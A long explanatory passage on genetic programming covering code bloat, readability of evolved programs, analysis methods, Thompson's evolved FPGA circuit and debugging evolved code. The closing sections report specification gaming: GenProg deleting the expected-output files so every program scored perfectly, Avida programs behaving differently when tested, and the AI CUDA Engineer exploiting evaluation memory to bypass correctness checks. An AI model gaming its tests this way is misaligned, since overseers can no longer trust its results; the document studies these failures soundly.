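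Finally, crossover produces many very small programs without changing the average size. Programs of one or two nodes can rarely solve a serious problem, so selection discards them and the average size rises. The next round of crossover then produces more of them. This process may operate alongside protection. In Langdon's run, 90% of the offspring with damaged scores took their root from a parent of below-average size.

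### Charging for length

The simplest common remedy is *parsimony pressure*, which subtracts a charge for length from each program's score:

adjusted score = score − c × length

The constant c is the number of points deducted for each node, so a longer program wins only if it gains more than c points for each additional node. Suppose the score is the percentage of spiral points classified correctly, and a 40-node program gets 95% right while a 140-node program gets 97% right. The last column below adds a one-node program that puts every point on the same spiral and gets half of them right.

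| Price per node (c) | 40 nodes, 95% right | 140 nodes, 97% right | 1 node, 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 49.99 |
| 0.05 | 93 | 90 | 49.95 |
| 2 | 15 | −183 | 48 |

The longer program scores highest at the lowest penalty per node, c. When c is 0.05, the 40-node program scores highest because its rival's 100 extra nodes add a penalty of 5 points and earn only 2. When c is 2, the useless program outscores both. Poli and colleagues warn that programs still bloat wildly if c is too small, and that evolution produces tiny programs that do nothing useful if c is too large. The right value depends on the problem, the instruction set and the other settings of the run.

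A newer version recalculates c, the penalty per unit of size, in every generation as the covariance of size and score divided by the variance of size. This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts score from size, so the penalty cancels the average advantage of larger programs. In test runs, this method kept the mean size close to its initial value.

When Koza applied parsimony pressure, a penalty on program size, from the beginning of a run, it tended to produce simple programs that were mediocre or poor at the task. He had some evidence that it was better to let evolution find a roughly working program first and shorten it afterwards. This is likely because an early program often needs several new nodes before its score improves, and the penalty applies from the first one.

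A fixed limit on size or depth is easier to set but has side effects. Many systems replace an oversized offspring with a copy of its parent. Parents close to the limit produce more oversized offspring, so the population fills up with copies of them. Another option is to delete inactive code in every generation, but *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an earlier finding that this made the search perform significantly worse, as one would expect if inactive code protects the working part of a program.

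### Restricting the code, or extracting it

Another approach is to restrict the form of programs from the start. In a typed system, every instruction has declared input and output types, and evolution may join only instructions whose types match. A grammar-guided system builds programs from rules like those that define a programming language. Pantridge and Spector (2020) observe in *Code Building Genetic Programming* that grammar-guided systems can produce source code in an ordinary language, but that people have to write additional grammars by hand to support new data types. Programs in Push, a language designed for evolution, are difficult to translate into ordinary code because their instructions pass values to one another through stacks.

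Pantridge and Spector's own system uses type declarations that programmers have already written, and it can turn its results into readable source code. One of their illustrations, in slightly simplified notation, is:

```
take(MyList, min(3, length(MyList)))
```

The program returns the first three items of a list, or the whole list if there are fewer. A programmer can read it easily because people named the functions `take`, `min` and `length` and gave each one a clear job. But a type checker would also accept useless code such as `min(3, 3)`, which is always 3.

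Banzhaf and Bakurov extract the active program from the tree without changing the evolutionary process. Their software runs the program on all the training data and records the output of every branch. It then finds branches with matching outputs and replaces the largest with the smallest, repeating this until no matches remain. In one of their examples, the software replaces X₁ + X₁ + X₁ with 3 × X₁, which was already present elsewhere in the tree.

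They tried this on five prediction problems with real data, evolving 100 programs for 100 generations with no depth limit. The extracted programs were on average two to three times smaller than the originals. Langdon's trees could be shrunk far more, probably because his runs were much longer and his operations could easily produce branches with a constant output.

Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried a looser version, which treats two branches as equivalent if their outputs are close. It made programs 10 to 20 times smaller. The average program in the population scored better, but the best programs, which are the ones people would use, got worse. In an example from a data set on concrete, it reduced one of the best programs to a single node, which they admit is of little use. The smaller reduction from the stricter version is therefore more relevant to somebody who wants to read a working program.

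Even the exact version guarantees the same output only on the training data, apart from rounding. With cases 0, 1 and 2, it could remove the whole extra term from the faulty formula and leave x² + x + 1, which happens to be correct. In another program it might delete code that handles a rare but important input, so the shortened program needs its own tests.

### Is there an evolutionary style?

Some researchers have suspected that evolved code would look strange even without the useless parts. In a 1998 talk about Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves and compete for computer time, the physicist Chris Adami predicted that the evolved programs would eventually become almost totally unreadable. He compared them to the code of a madman, because everything in them served two or more purposes.

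The mathematician Torbjörn Lundh, in *In search of an evolutionary coding style*, tried to turn this impression into numbers. He proposed several measures, including how often a program reuses its parts and what fraction of them one could remove without changing the output. For his experiment he used an older set, the Halstead measures, which only require counting symbols. Operators are the actions in a program, and operands are the things they act on. One of the measures is:

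difficulty = (distinct operators × total operands) / (2 × distinct operands)

Lundh calculated the difficulty of one Avida program that had appeared after 19,441 generations. It had 19 distinct operators and only 3 distinct operands, which it used 31 times in all, so its difficulty was 19 × 31 / 6, or about 98. For comparison, he estimated the counts for two hand-made programs that would do the same logical tasks, but he didn't write either one. One would have a loop for each task, and the other would have no loops except for copying itself. On a plot of all the measures, these two were closer to each other than to the evolved program.

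Lundh acknowledges that three programs are too few to support a statistical result. Halstead difficulty is also a problematic measure because it rises whenever a program uses a few operands many times, whether a person wrote the program or it evolved. Renaming a variable from `total` to `q7` or deleting every comment would not change the score. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether evolution has a style, and even less about whether people can read evolved programs.

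### What remains after the cleaning

An evolved program can be hard to read even after somebody has removed all the inactive code. The instructions still have the names that people gave them, but the intermediate results have none. A programmer who calculates a midpoint will often store it under a name such as `middle`, while in an evolved tree the same calculation is an unnamed branch. The program also has no comments, and nobody had reasons for writing it that a comment could record.

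The biggest difficulty is probably the lack of clear parts. Programmers usually divide a program into pieces that each do one job, so a reader can understand one piece and then treat it as a unit. Crossover moves branches without regard to these divisions, and programs don't ordinarily score higher for having them. The repeated piece of the spiral formula, for example, does two jobs. Two of its four copies help decide which of two values to use, and the other two help calculate a value. A reader could name the piece, but it is hard to think of a name that would explain anything.

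In the mid-2000s, Timmis, Amos and colleagues wrote in *Going Back to our Roots* that genetic programming was useful only for programs comparable to about 50 to 250 lines of code, unless people engineered a modular structure into them. Koza had developed a way to do that with automatically defined functions, which let evolution build subroutines and call them from the main program. Programmers routinely read ordinary code of 250 lines, so length alone doesn't explain why evolved code is hard to read.

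Koza thought people overrated parsimony. He considered it a matter of human taste and pointed out that natural systems often lack it. For example, the nerve circuit that makes a crayfish flip away from danger works well even though it contains loops an engineer could remove. He was right that a program need not be short or elegant to work, and the evidence on protection suggests that surplus code can help evolution preserve good solutions. An engineer who only wants to classify the spiral points has no reason to prefer a shorter formula with the same results.

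But length has practical drawbacks, whatever one's taste. Poli and colleagues note that large programs take more computing to evolve and run, and may do worse on new inputs. The crayfish is also a poor comparison for software, because nobody has to approve its nerve circuit or revise it when requirements change. People have to do both with many programs, and then it matters how much code they must read and whether it has parts they can understand separately. Koza's practice of finding a working program and then shortening it removes much of the surplus length, but the programmer still has to work out the missing names and divisions from what the code does.

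## How evolved programs have been explained afterwards

People explaining an evolved program usually have more than its text to work with. They can rerun the search to get other programs that do the same job, keep a record of the program's ancestors, or run altered copies of it. Since about 2024, researchers have also used language models to explain what evolved code does.

### Comparing independent solutions

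The array-search experiment produced 35 correct binary searches, each from a separate run. To help read them, Wolfson and colleagues built a system called G-PEA (GP Post-Evolutionary Analysis), which looks for pieces of code that recur in different programs. The idea comes from biology, where a stretch of DNA shared by many species probably does something important.

Exact copies are rare because programs can do the same thing in different ways, and no procedure can decide in general whether two pieces of code are equivalent. G-PEA therefore estimates from their structure how similarly two pieces behave. It gives each pair a distance between 0 and 1, where 0 means equivalent and 1 means that it found no sign of similarity. In the notation used earlier, this piece comes from one of the evolved programs (`pass` means do nothing):

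```
if KEY > array[INDEX]:
    M0 = MID
else:
    if KEY > array[INDEX]:
        if KEY > array[INDEX]:
            pass
        else:
            if KEY > array[INDEX]:
                INDEX = MID
```

And this one comes from another:

```
if array[INDEX] < KEY:
    M0 = MID
```

The distance between two conditionals with equivalent tests is the average of the distances between their matching branches. Here the upper branches are identical, so their distance is 0. G-PEA compares the lower branch of the longer piece with doing nothing. It assumes that each test is as likely to succeed as to fail. `INDEX = MID` runs in only one of the eight combinations of outcomes of the three nested tests, so the distance between the lower branches is 1/8. The average of 0 and 1/8 is 0.0625.

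The two pieces are equivalent. The nested code runs only if the key is not larger than the entry, so the same test fails again there. G-PEA does not use this context, but the distance was small enough to flag the pair.

Wolfson and colleagues first cleaned up the programs with simple rules, such as deleting `INDEX = INDEX`, after which each program had between 17 and 175 nodes. G-PEA then searched for clusters of pieces from different programs in which any two pieces were within a distance of 0.3, a threshold the researchers found by trial. They print three clusters, each with pieces from six or seven of the 35 programs.

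One cluster contains a standard step of binary search, which lowers `M1` when the key is smaller than the entry just examined. Another has a less obvious purpose:

```
if KEY == array[INDEX]:
    pass
else:
    INDEX = MID
```

Like the odd line in the 14-node program, this piece helps when the key is in the upper of two neighbouring positions. The programs that use it first set `INDEX` to `M1`. If the key is there, `INDEX` stays the same, and otherwise it returns to the midpoint. Someone reading only one program might have dismissed this code as clutter. In at least two programs in the cluster, the piece never ran, perhaps because crossover had copied it from a program that used it. A recurring piece is therefore worth investigating, but it may do nothing in a particular program.

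The third cluster contains a 41-node piece of code that makes the same comparison five times, and an equivalent piece with 20 nodes. Working out which branches can run shows that both do exactly what the 14-node program does.

A person must still interpret G-PEA's clusters by working out what the members of each have in common. G-PEA also misses some matches. Right after `INDEX = MID`, the instructions `M1 = INDEX` and `M1 = MID` do the same thing, yet G-PEA assigns them the maximum distance of 1. The method needs several successful runs, which took about two days each on average, and somebody has to choose how much each kind of edit adds to the distance for each programming language. On a problem without a known solution, researchers might learn from a cluster that a piece of code mattered without learning much about why.

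### Tracing ancestry

If the computer has kept the winning program's ancestors, a researcher can look for the change that first produced a behaviour. Koza traced his spiral formula this way. The most thorough example is *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), in which Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reconstructed an entire line of descent in Avida, the system of self-copying programs that Adami had expected to become unreadable.

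The ancestral program had 50 instructions. Fifteen of them copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying was imperfect. A program that evolved to perform any of nine logical operations received extra processing time, which allowed it to reproduce faster. The hardest operation, EQU, takes two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, along with instructions that move the data.

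In the population the researchers studied most closely, the most common program at the end was 344 steps from the ancestor, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased the program's rate of reproduction, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it.

One of the harmful mutations, at step 110, came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. It destroyed the program's ability to perform the simple NAND operation and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. To test whether this sequence was a coincidence, Lenski and colleagues took the first program that performed EQU and reversed the harmful mutation. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary in that program.

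Nobody could have learned this from the final code alone. But the history can also mislead someone who looks only at the step where a behaviour appeared. A single mutation at step 111 completed the mechanism for EQU, which depended on 35 instructions. Most of these had entered the program earlier, often while serving other purposes, so reading only the instruction introduced at step 111 would explain very little.

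Each program in this study had one parent, so its ancestry was a single line. With crossover, the number of ancestors can double with every generation back. Tracing a behaviour in ordinary genetic programming may therefore mean following many branches, which is possible only if someone set up the run to save them.

### Disabling parts

Lenski and colleagues got the figure of 35 instructions by taking the first program that performed EQU, which had 60 instructions, and replacing each one in turn with an instruction that did nothing. In 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU. The same tests showed that 22 of those 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler operations, so the program could not be divided into one block for EQU and separate blocks for everything else.

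Disabling instructions one at a time requires only a copy of the program and a way to test it, but it can miss parts that matter. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and in one of them the first program to perform it seemed to need only 17 instructions. The researchers had written an EQU program with 19, which they thought was probably the shortest possible. But the evolved program was partly redundant. If two pieces of code can each do a job, disabling either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither is needed.

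Disabling instructions in pairs would catch that case, but a program of 60 instructions would require 1,770 tests. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for larger groups. Even with a complete list of the necessary instructions, a reader would not know what each one contributes.

### Asking a language model

A language model can produce an explanation of an evolved program from its text alone. *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models* (2024) presents a dashboard with a chatbot that answers questions about evolved formulas, and illustrates it with three case studies. The difficulty since then has been checking whether such explanations are right.

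In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) used ChatGPT 4.0 to explain evolved rules for scheduling jobs in a factory. They planned to assess how faithfully the explanations described the rules, but the paper includes only one sample of the model's analysis and no measure of accuracy. They acknowledge that the model may introduce inaccuracies.

The sample contains at least one. The model wrote that a certain formula "optimizes routing using slack and transport times", where slack is the time a job has to spare before it is due. The formula uses transport time, processing times, the number of operations remaining and the state of the queue. It does not contain slack or the due date. In another formula, the model's explanation passes over this piece:

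`(* (Min NPT W) (- NIQ NIQ))`

`W` is the importance of the job, `NPT` is a processing time and `NIQ` is the number of operations in the queue. Since `NIQ` minus itself is zero, the whole piece is always zero, and the job's importance has no effect there. Yet the formula appeared in the model's explanation as an example of how the rules use importance. Other parts of the formula do contain `W`, so this may not be an outright mistake, but readers need an explanation to point out such details. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than ChatGPT 4.0 and would probably do better on both formulas.

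Some later work gives the models stricter instructions. In *InferenceEvolve* (2026), a study of evolved programs that estimate causal effects from data, researchers told three models to describe only what the code implemented and not to speculate or discuss absent steps. The researchers separately compared the text of each program with standard code for seven known methods. Readers can check a model's description against these comparisons, although programs with similar text can behave differently.

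*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for model-driven evolution with an assistant that explains programs and attaches notes to particular lines. Twelve people who tried it gave its help in understanding code a median rating of 7 out of 7. This rating doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct, since people can find a wrong explanation useful, at least until they rely on it.

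Mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for model-driven evolution, relied on such explanations much less. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The evolved programs could be over 1,000 lines long. The mathematicians used the system's short summaries, written by a language model, to decide which programs to examine more closely. The researchers call these summaries "vague overviews". To judge the results, the mathematicians mostly looked at the scores, the mathematical objects the programs had constructed, and pictures of those objects. This is a sensible way to check a construction, but it doesn't explain how the program found it.

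Researchers can also reduce the problem by choosing a program that needs less explaining. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior* (2026) studied programs that AlphaEvolve had evolved to predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The researchers analysed the simplest programs that fitted the data well, rather than those that fitted best. They treat even these as hypotheses about the players. A program's text can explain its predictions, but a person may make the same moves for different reasons.

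*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) proposes a more direct test for explanations of faulty programs. After explaining the original program, a model explains altered versions of it, some equivalent to the original and some not. The model then judges whether each new explanation also applies to the original. If its explanation of the original was correct, the explanations of equivalent versions should apply and the others should not. The test would suit evolved code well, since removing inactive code is an easy way to make an equivalent version. But because the same model writes and judges the explanations, it could pass the test by misinterpreting the program in the same way each time.

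It is safer to derive a prediction from the explanation and test it by running the program. If a scheduling rule really uses slack, changing only a job's slack should sometimes change its priority. One of the researchers behind EvoMaestro similarly used measurements to answer a question raised by a model's summary while he was evolving programs that route traffic in a computing cluster. According to the summary, the best programs adapted the number of attempts they made, and he wondered whether they were using all of the 50 seconds allowed. The longest run of the programs he examined had taken 20 seconds. He asked the system for a version that kept searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500.

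### A circuit without a clock

Anyone who knew the code and the input of these programs could in principle work out the output. This was not true of the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996).

He used a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip with many small cells whose functions and connections a user can change by writing to the chip's memory. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours or pass signals through unchanged. Evolution set the 1,800 bits that configured a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Because the search varied strings of bits instead of program trees, it was a genetic algorithm rather than genetic programming, but it used much the same loop of scoring, selection, crossover and mutation.

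The circuit received a signal that switched between low and high voltage at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second). It had to hold its output steady at one voltage for the slower signal and at another for the faster one. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting the ticks in each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell on the chip responds in less than five billionths of a second, while a cycle of the slower signal lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people told him, or at least believed, that it couldn't be done.

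The computer loaded each of the 50 candidates onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Each candidate took five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The best of the random starting circuits had a constant output and scored above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, it was producing waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and from then on the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

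To find the working part of the circuit, Thompson first traced every connected path that led to the output, which eliminated about half the cells. A computer program then repeatedly picked a cell, fixed its output at a constant value and tested the circuit again. If the circuit still worked as well, the program left that cell fixed and went on to another. Keeping the earlier cells fixed helped identify parts that could substitute for each other, which testing one cell at a time could miss. Fixing any one of certain cells in the top left corner made too little difference for the tests to detect, but fixing all of them made the circuit noticeably worse, so Thompson checked those cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

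The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of the cells that Thompson could not hold constant without harming its performance had no connected path to the output. Holding one cell's logical function constant badly damaged the circuit even though the result of that function went nowhere, but two active signals did pass through the cell. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

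The circuit also depended on its position on the chip and its temperature. It worked across the roughly 10°C range in which the population had evolved. But when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the frequencies it could separate shifted and its output became slightly unreliable. When he loaded the same configuration onto a different region of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution there restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type.

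### What the analysis found

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published a detailed analysis of the circuit in 1999. They first drew it as a diagram of logic gates, as if it were an ordinary digital circuit. They divided the diagram into three parts, A, B and C, all of which contained loops where a gate's output could affect its own input. Digital designers normally allow such loops to act only at fixed moments, so that every gate has time to settle.

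The diagram showed that a high input to the circuit broke all the loops in parts A and B. It did this through gates such as OR gates, whose output is 1 if one input is 1, whatever the other input is. Within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), A and B settled into a fixed state and stayed there until the input went low again.

Experiments then showed that the circuit needed only a single high pulse, not a continuous tone. The output took the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. A pulse lasts 500,000 nanoseconds in the slow tone and 50,000 in the fast one. The output therefore depended on the pulse's length, although according to the diagram nearly everything in the circuit was still during the pulse. Part C, which holds the output, was also steady during that time.

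Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in several ways:

- They measured the chip's power consumption, which returned to its resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while it was working, and saw no activity.
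- They suspected that pulses too brief to see at the pin might be circulating, so they built a detector for them out of two spare cells. It found none in any of the loops.
- They simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray electrical effects. The simulation confirmed that the circuit settled quickly, but it never told the tones apart.
- They rebuilt the circuit from separate chips and imitated the original delays. That version didn't work either.

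They also examined the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. The output of the circuit immediately before it always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

This clue helped Thompson and Layzell explain most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate, and the pattern of oscillation in the first 100 nanoseconds or so depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output. They reproduced this last stage in simulation and found that it depended on the precise delays of the signals leaving A. The unconnected cells all lay on or beside the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in the simulation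 had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip.

They never explained how the length of the pulse affected the state in which A began. They ruled out continuing activity in the circuit, heat produced by the circuit itself, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a while between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that a tiny unintended store of electric charge slowly filled or drained during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

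### The question they could answer

Anyone could have translated the 1,800 configuration bits into a logic diagram, but the bits alone would not have been enough to predict the circuit's behaviour. Two circuits with the same diagram behaved differently, and the same bits gave different results on different pieces of silicon, because the behaviour also depended on physical properties of the chip that the configuration did not describe.

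This problem affects ordinary evolved software much less. Processor designers follow rules that keep small physical differences from affecting the results, so someone can work out what an evolved binary search will return on any working computer by reading its code. Physical details matter again if the score includes a measure such as running time, since the fastest program on one processor may not be the fastest on another.

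Thompson and Layzell did not know how the circuit measured a pulse, but they could still assess whether it was likely to misbehave in the long term. Even simple systems with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour. An evolutionary search with tests of a few seconds would not detect this, and somebody might install the resulting circuit without knowing about the danger. In this circuit, however, every high half of the input wave forces the logic back into a known, stable state. Any strange behaviour building up slowly in the loops would have to survive thousands of these resets every second, so Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely.

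The reset in their argument can't erase everything physical, because whatever records the length of a pulse must survive the reset for at least as long as the pulse lasts. But a single long pulse switches the output even after a series of short ones, which suggests that earlier pulses leave little trace. Their argument also doesn't cover ageing, changes in temperature or a move to another chip, which an engineer would need to test or analyse separately.

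### Systems without separate parts

Thompson and Layzell warned that it may be impossible to explain an evolved system by dividing it into parts and saying what each one does. They thought that people should then ask precise questions about how the whole system behaves, instead of vaguely demanding to understand it. For example, a researcher can ask whether every internal state of a circuit leads to the same state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. The researcher can learn a lot about the circuit's reliability from the answer without assigning a function to any cell.

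Their own results suggest that the contrast is less sharp. They could roughly assign functions to the parts, with A producing a difference in timing and B and C converting it into a steady output. This description fails in detail because the circuit also depends on the delays between the parts and on cells that belong to none of them in the logic diagram. The EQU program was similar, since many of its instructions served several operations at once. The recurring pieces of the evolved search programs, however, had fairly clear functions. Whether an evolved system has separable parts seems to need checking case by case.

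Thompson's circuit also bears on Hillis's suspicion that some evolved programs have no story of causes and effects. It looked like an excellent candidate, but two people with ordinary laboratory equipment worked out most of its causes and effects. The part they could not explain had a physical cause that they had not identified.

Still, an engineer who designed a circuit knows more than the answers to a list of questions. She can answer new questions about it, and she usually knows what to change if the requirements change. Naur considered this ability central to a programmer's understanding. Thompson and Layzell's analysis does not explain how to make the circuit separate 2 kHz from 20 kHz. Someone who wanted that would probably have to evolve another circuit and then check again whether it was safe to leave running.

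## Finding and fixing faults in code nobody wrote

To debug an ordinary program, a programmer reproduces the fault, finds the lines that cause it, works out what their author meant them to do, and changes them. The first two steps are much the same for an evolved program. If it always gives the same output for the same input, the programmer can reproduce the fault, then trace or disable instructions to see which ones affect it. But the third step is impossible, because nobody meant an evolved line to do anything in particular. A hand-written line that should add up a column of prices is wrong if it leaves out the last price. In evolved code, only the program as a whole can be wrong, when its results are not what people wanted.

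An evolved program can fall short of what people intended when they set up the search, usually for one of three reasons. The fitness function may reward the wrong thing, the fitness cases may leave something out, or the search may have stopped before it found a good enough program. To tell these apart, a programmer can compute the program's score on just an input that causes trouble.

- If the score is good, the fitness function is rewarding something that people don't want.
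- If the score is bad and the fitness cases included nothing like this input, the cases left something out.
- If the score is bad and the cases did include such inputs, the search stopped short. The computer returned the best program it had, although the score showed that it still made mistakes.

A bug in the scoring software counts as a fault in the fitness function, because selection depends on the score the computer actually produces. If a search stops before finding a correct program, running it longer will not always help, because the instruction set may be unable to express one.

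### A program that misses the last key

Some runs of the array-search experiment ended with a program that failed on a single key. The following program, constructed for illustration, has this kind of fault:

```
INDEX = MID
if KEY > array[INDEX]:
    M0 = MID
elif KEY < array[INDEX]:
    M1 = MID
```

In the sorted array 12, 19, 25, 40, 58, 61, 77, 90, a search for 90 examines positions 3, 5 and 6. The loop then ends and the program returns 6 instead of 7. It can never reach position 7 because `MID` rounds down. A search for any other key succeeds because the program reaches the key within three passes and stays there, as neither condition is true. The program fails to find the last element in any array of two or more elements.

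This program would be off by one place once in each of the 99 training arrays, which gives it a fitness of about 0.01. The training cases therefore include the searches that fail, and the fitness function penalises them, so the fault is that the evolutionary search stopped before it found a correct program. The cases would be at fault if the researchers had never searched for the last key, and the fitness function would be at fault if they had accepted any answer within one place of the key.

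It is harder to say which line is wrong. Every line belongs in a binary search, and a programmer could blame the rounding, the starting value of `M1` or a missing instruction. Here is what happens if she changes each of these by hand:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Round `MID` up instead of down | Finds the last key but misses the first one in every array |
| Start `M1` at n instead of n − 1 | Finds the last key but misses the first one if the array has 2, 4, 8, 16 or any other power of two entries |
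| Add `INDEX = M1` after `M0 = MID` | Finds every key |

The second change is the most dangerous because it looks right and works on an array of ten entries. It fails because arrays whose length is a power of two now need one more pass than the loop allows. Rerunning the original fitness cases would reveal the fault as six errors in 5,049 searches.

### Three ways to repair it

Editing by hand takes little work if somebody understands the program, and it leaves the rest of the code unchanged. For a five-line program, this is clearly the best choice. But some of the programs from the experiment were far longer, and a programmer editing one of those may not know what else depends on the line she changes. Her correction will also be lost if somebody later runs the search again and installs the new result.

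She could instead add fitness cases and evolve a program from scratch. Adding more arrays would do little, because the cases already include a search for the last key in every array. But she could count those searches several times, so that a program that finds the last key but makes a few other mistakes scores better than this one. At the 70% success rate that Wolfson and colleagues had, two new runs would have a 91% chance of producing at least one perfect program, though each might take days. Newer systems can be quicker. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that evolving one program for a graphics processor costs about $5 in language model fees and takes less than two hours on four processors.

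The larger problem is that a new run will probably return a different program, possibly with different faults, and what people learned from reading or using the old one may not apply. For example, a programmer who does a new run because the program misses the last key could get one that misses the first key instead.

The remaining option is to continue evolving from the faulty program by filling a new population with copies and variants of it. This keeps most of the code, so a person may have to read only the changes. Wolfson and colleagues mention an earlier software repair project by Forrest and colleagues, which identified the changes by comparing the evolved program with the original. The search can get stuck, however, because all of the starting programs share the fault and almost any change to a nearly perfect program makes it worse. The runs that ended with a single missed key had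 probably been stuck like this for some time. A repair that passes every test can also still be wrong.

### Programs that met the score and not the purpose

In the last-key example, the score at least showed that something was wrong. Faults are harder to notice when the score is perfect. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, many of them of this kind, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the stories from 90 submissions partly for their entertainment value, so the collection doesn't show how often such results occur. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

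Several of the stories concern GenProg, which Westley Weimer and others developed to evolve repairs for faulty programs written by people. It scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. Lehman and colleagues don't record how people noticed either fault, but running the programs and checking their output would have revealed both.

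Reading the code was less useful in another GenProg experiment. The fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted those text files, and the test software assigned a perfect score to every program when the files were missing. Someone could have read most of these programs in full without learning why they scored so well, because the cause was in a different program and in the test software.

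In 1997, Robert Feldt also became suspicious of an implausibly good score while evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and came to suspect the simulator. The evolved software was braking so hard that the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Someone reading the control software might have noticed the violent braking, but would have needed to know about the simulator's arithmetic to explain the score.

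In an experiment in Avida, Charles Ofria tried to prevent programs from evolving faster reproduction by measuring every mutant in a separate test environment and deleting those that reproduced faster than their parents. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then rose, so Ofria examined the test environment. He found that it always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. He made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. Programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent while the programs were running.

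The structure of the evolved system was more revealing in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, which should have made the task impossible. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its previous choice. They fixed this gap in the fitness cases by randomising the order.

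A suspicious result can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a program for a task like Langdon's, in which a program has to pick out one of its inputs. The evolved program seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to find a bug in the scoring, but when they tested the program on every possible case, it was always right. They read the code carefully and found that it used the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

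### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses AI models to evolve *kernels*, small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Outside analysts could not verify the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

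The tasks came from a benchmark called KernelBench. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how an exploit involving memory can work. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluation code reads the output from memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation. Anyone who read such a kernel would see that it calculated nothing. In another exploit, the model writes a genuine kernel but never calls it, so a reader has to check the surrounding code as well.

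When Lange and colleagues, also at Sakana, later ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks, the kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the standard code. After the researchers removed flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49. One of the flawed tasks includes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so the softmax always gives 1 and the final output doesn't depend on the input. The evolved kernel used the constant 1 and ran about 124 times as fast.

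No test of this kernel's output could have exposed the shortcut, because the output was correct. The fault was in the choice of task. But anyone who read the code would have found the shortcut, because the language model had left a comment: "Since we're applying softmax to a single value, it's always 1.0". Such comments make faults easier to find in model-driven evolution than in ordinary genetic programming, which leaves none.

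The system's fitness cases measured each kernel's speed on only one input size. On other sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, but a more complex kernel kept its advantage.

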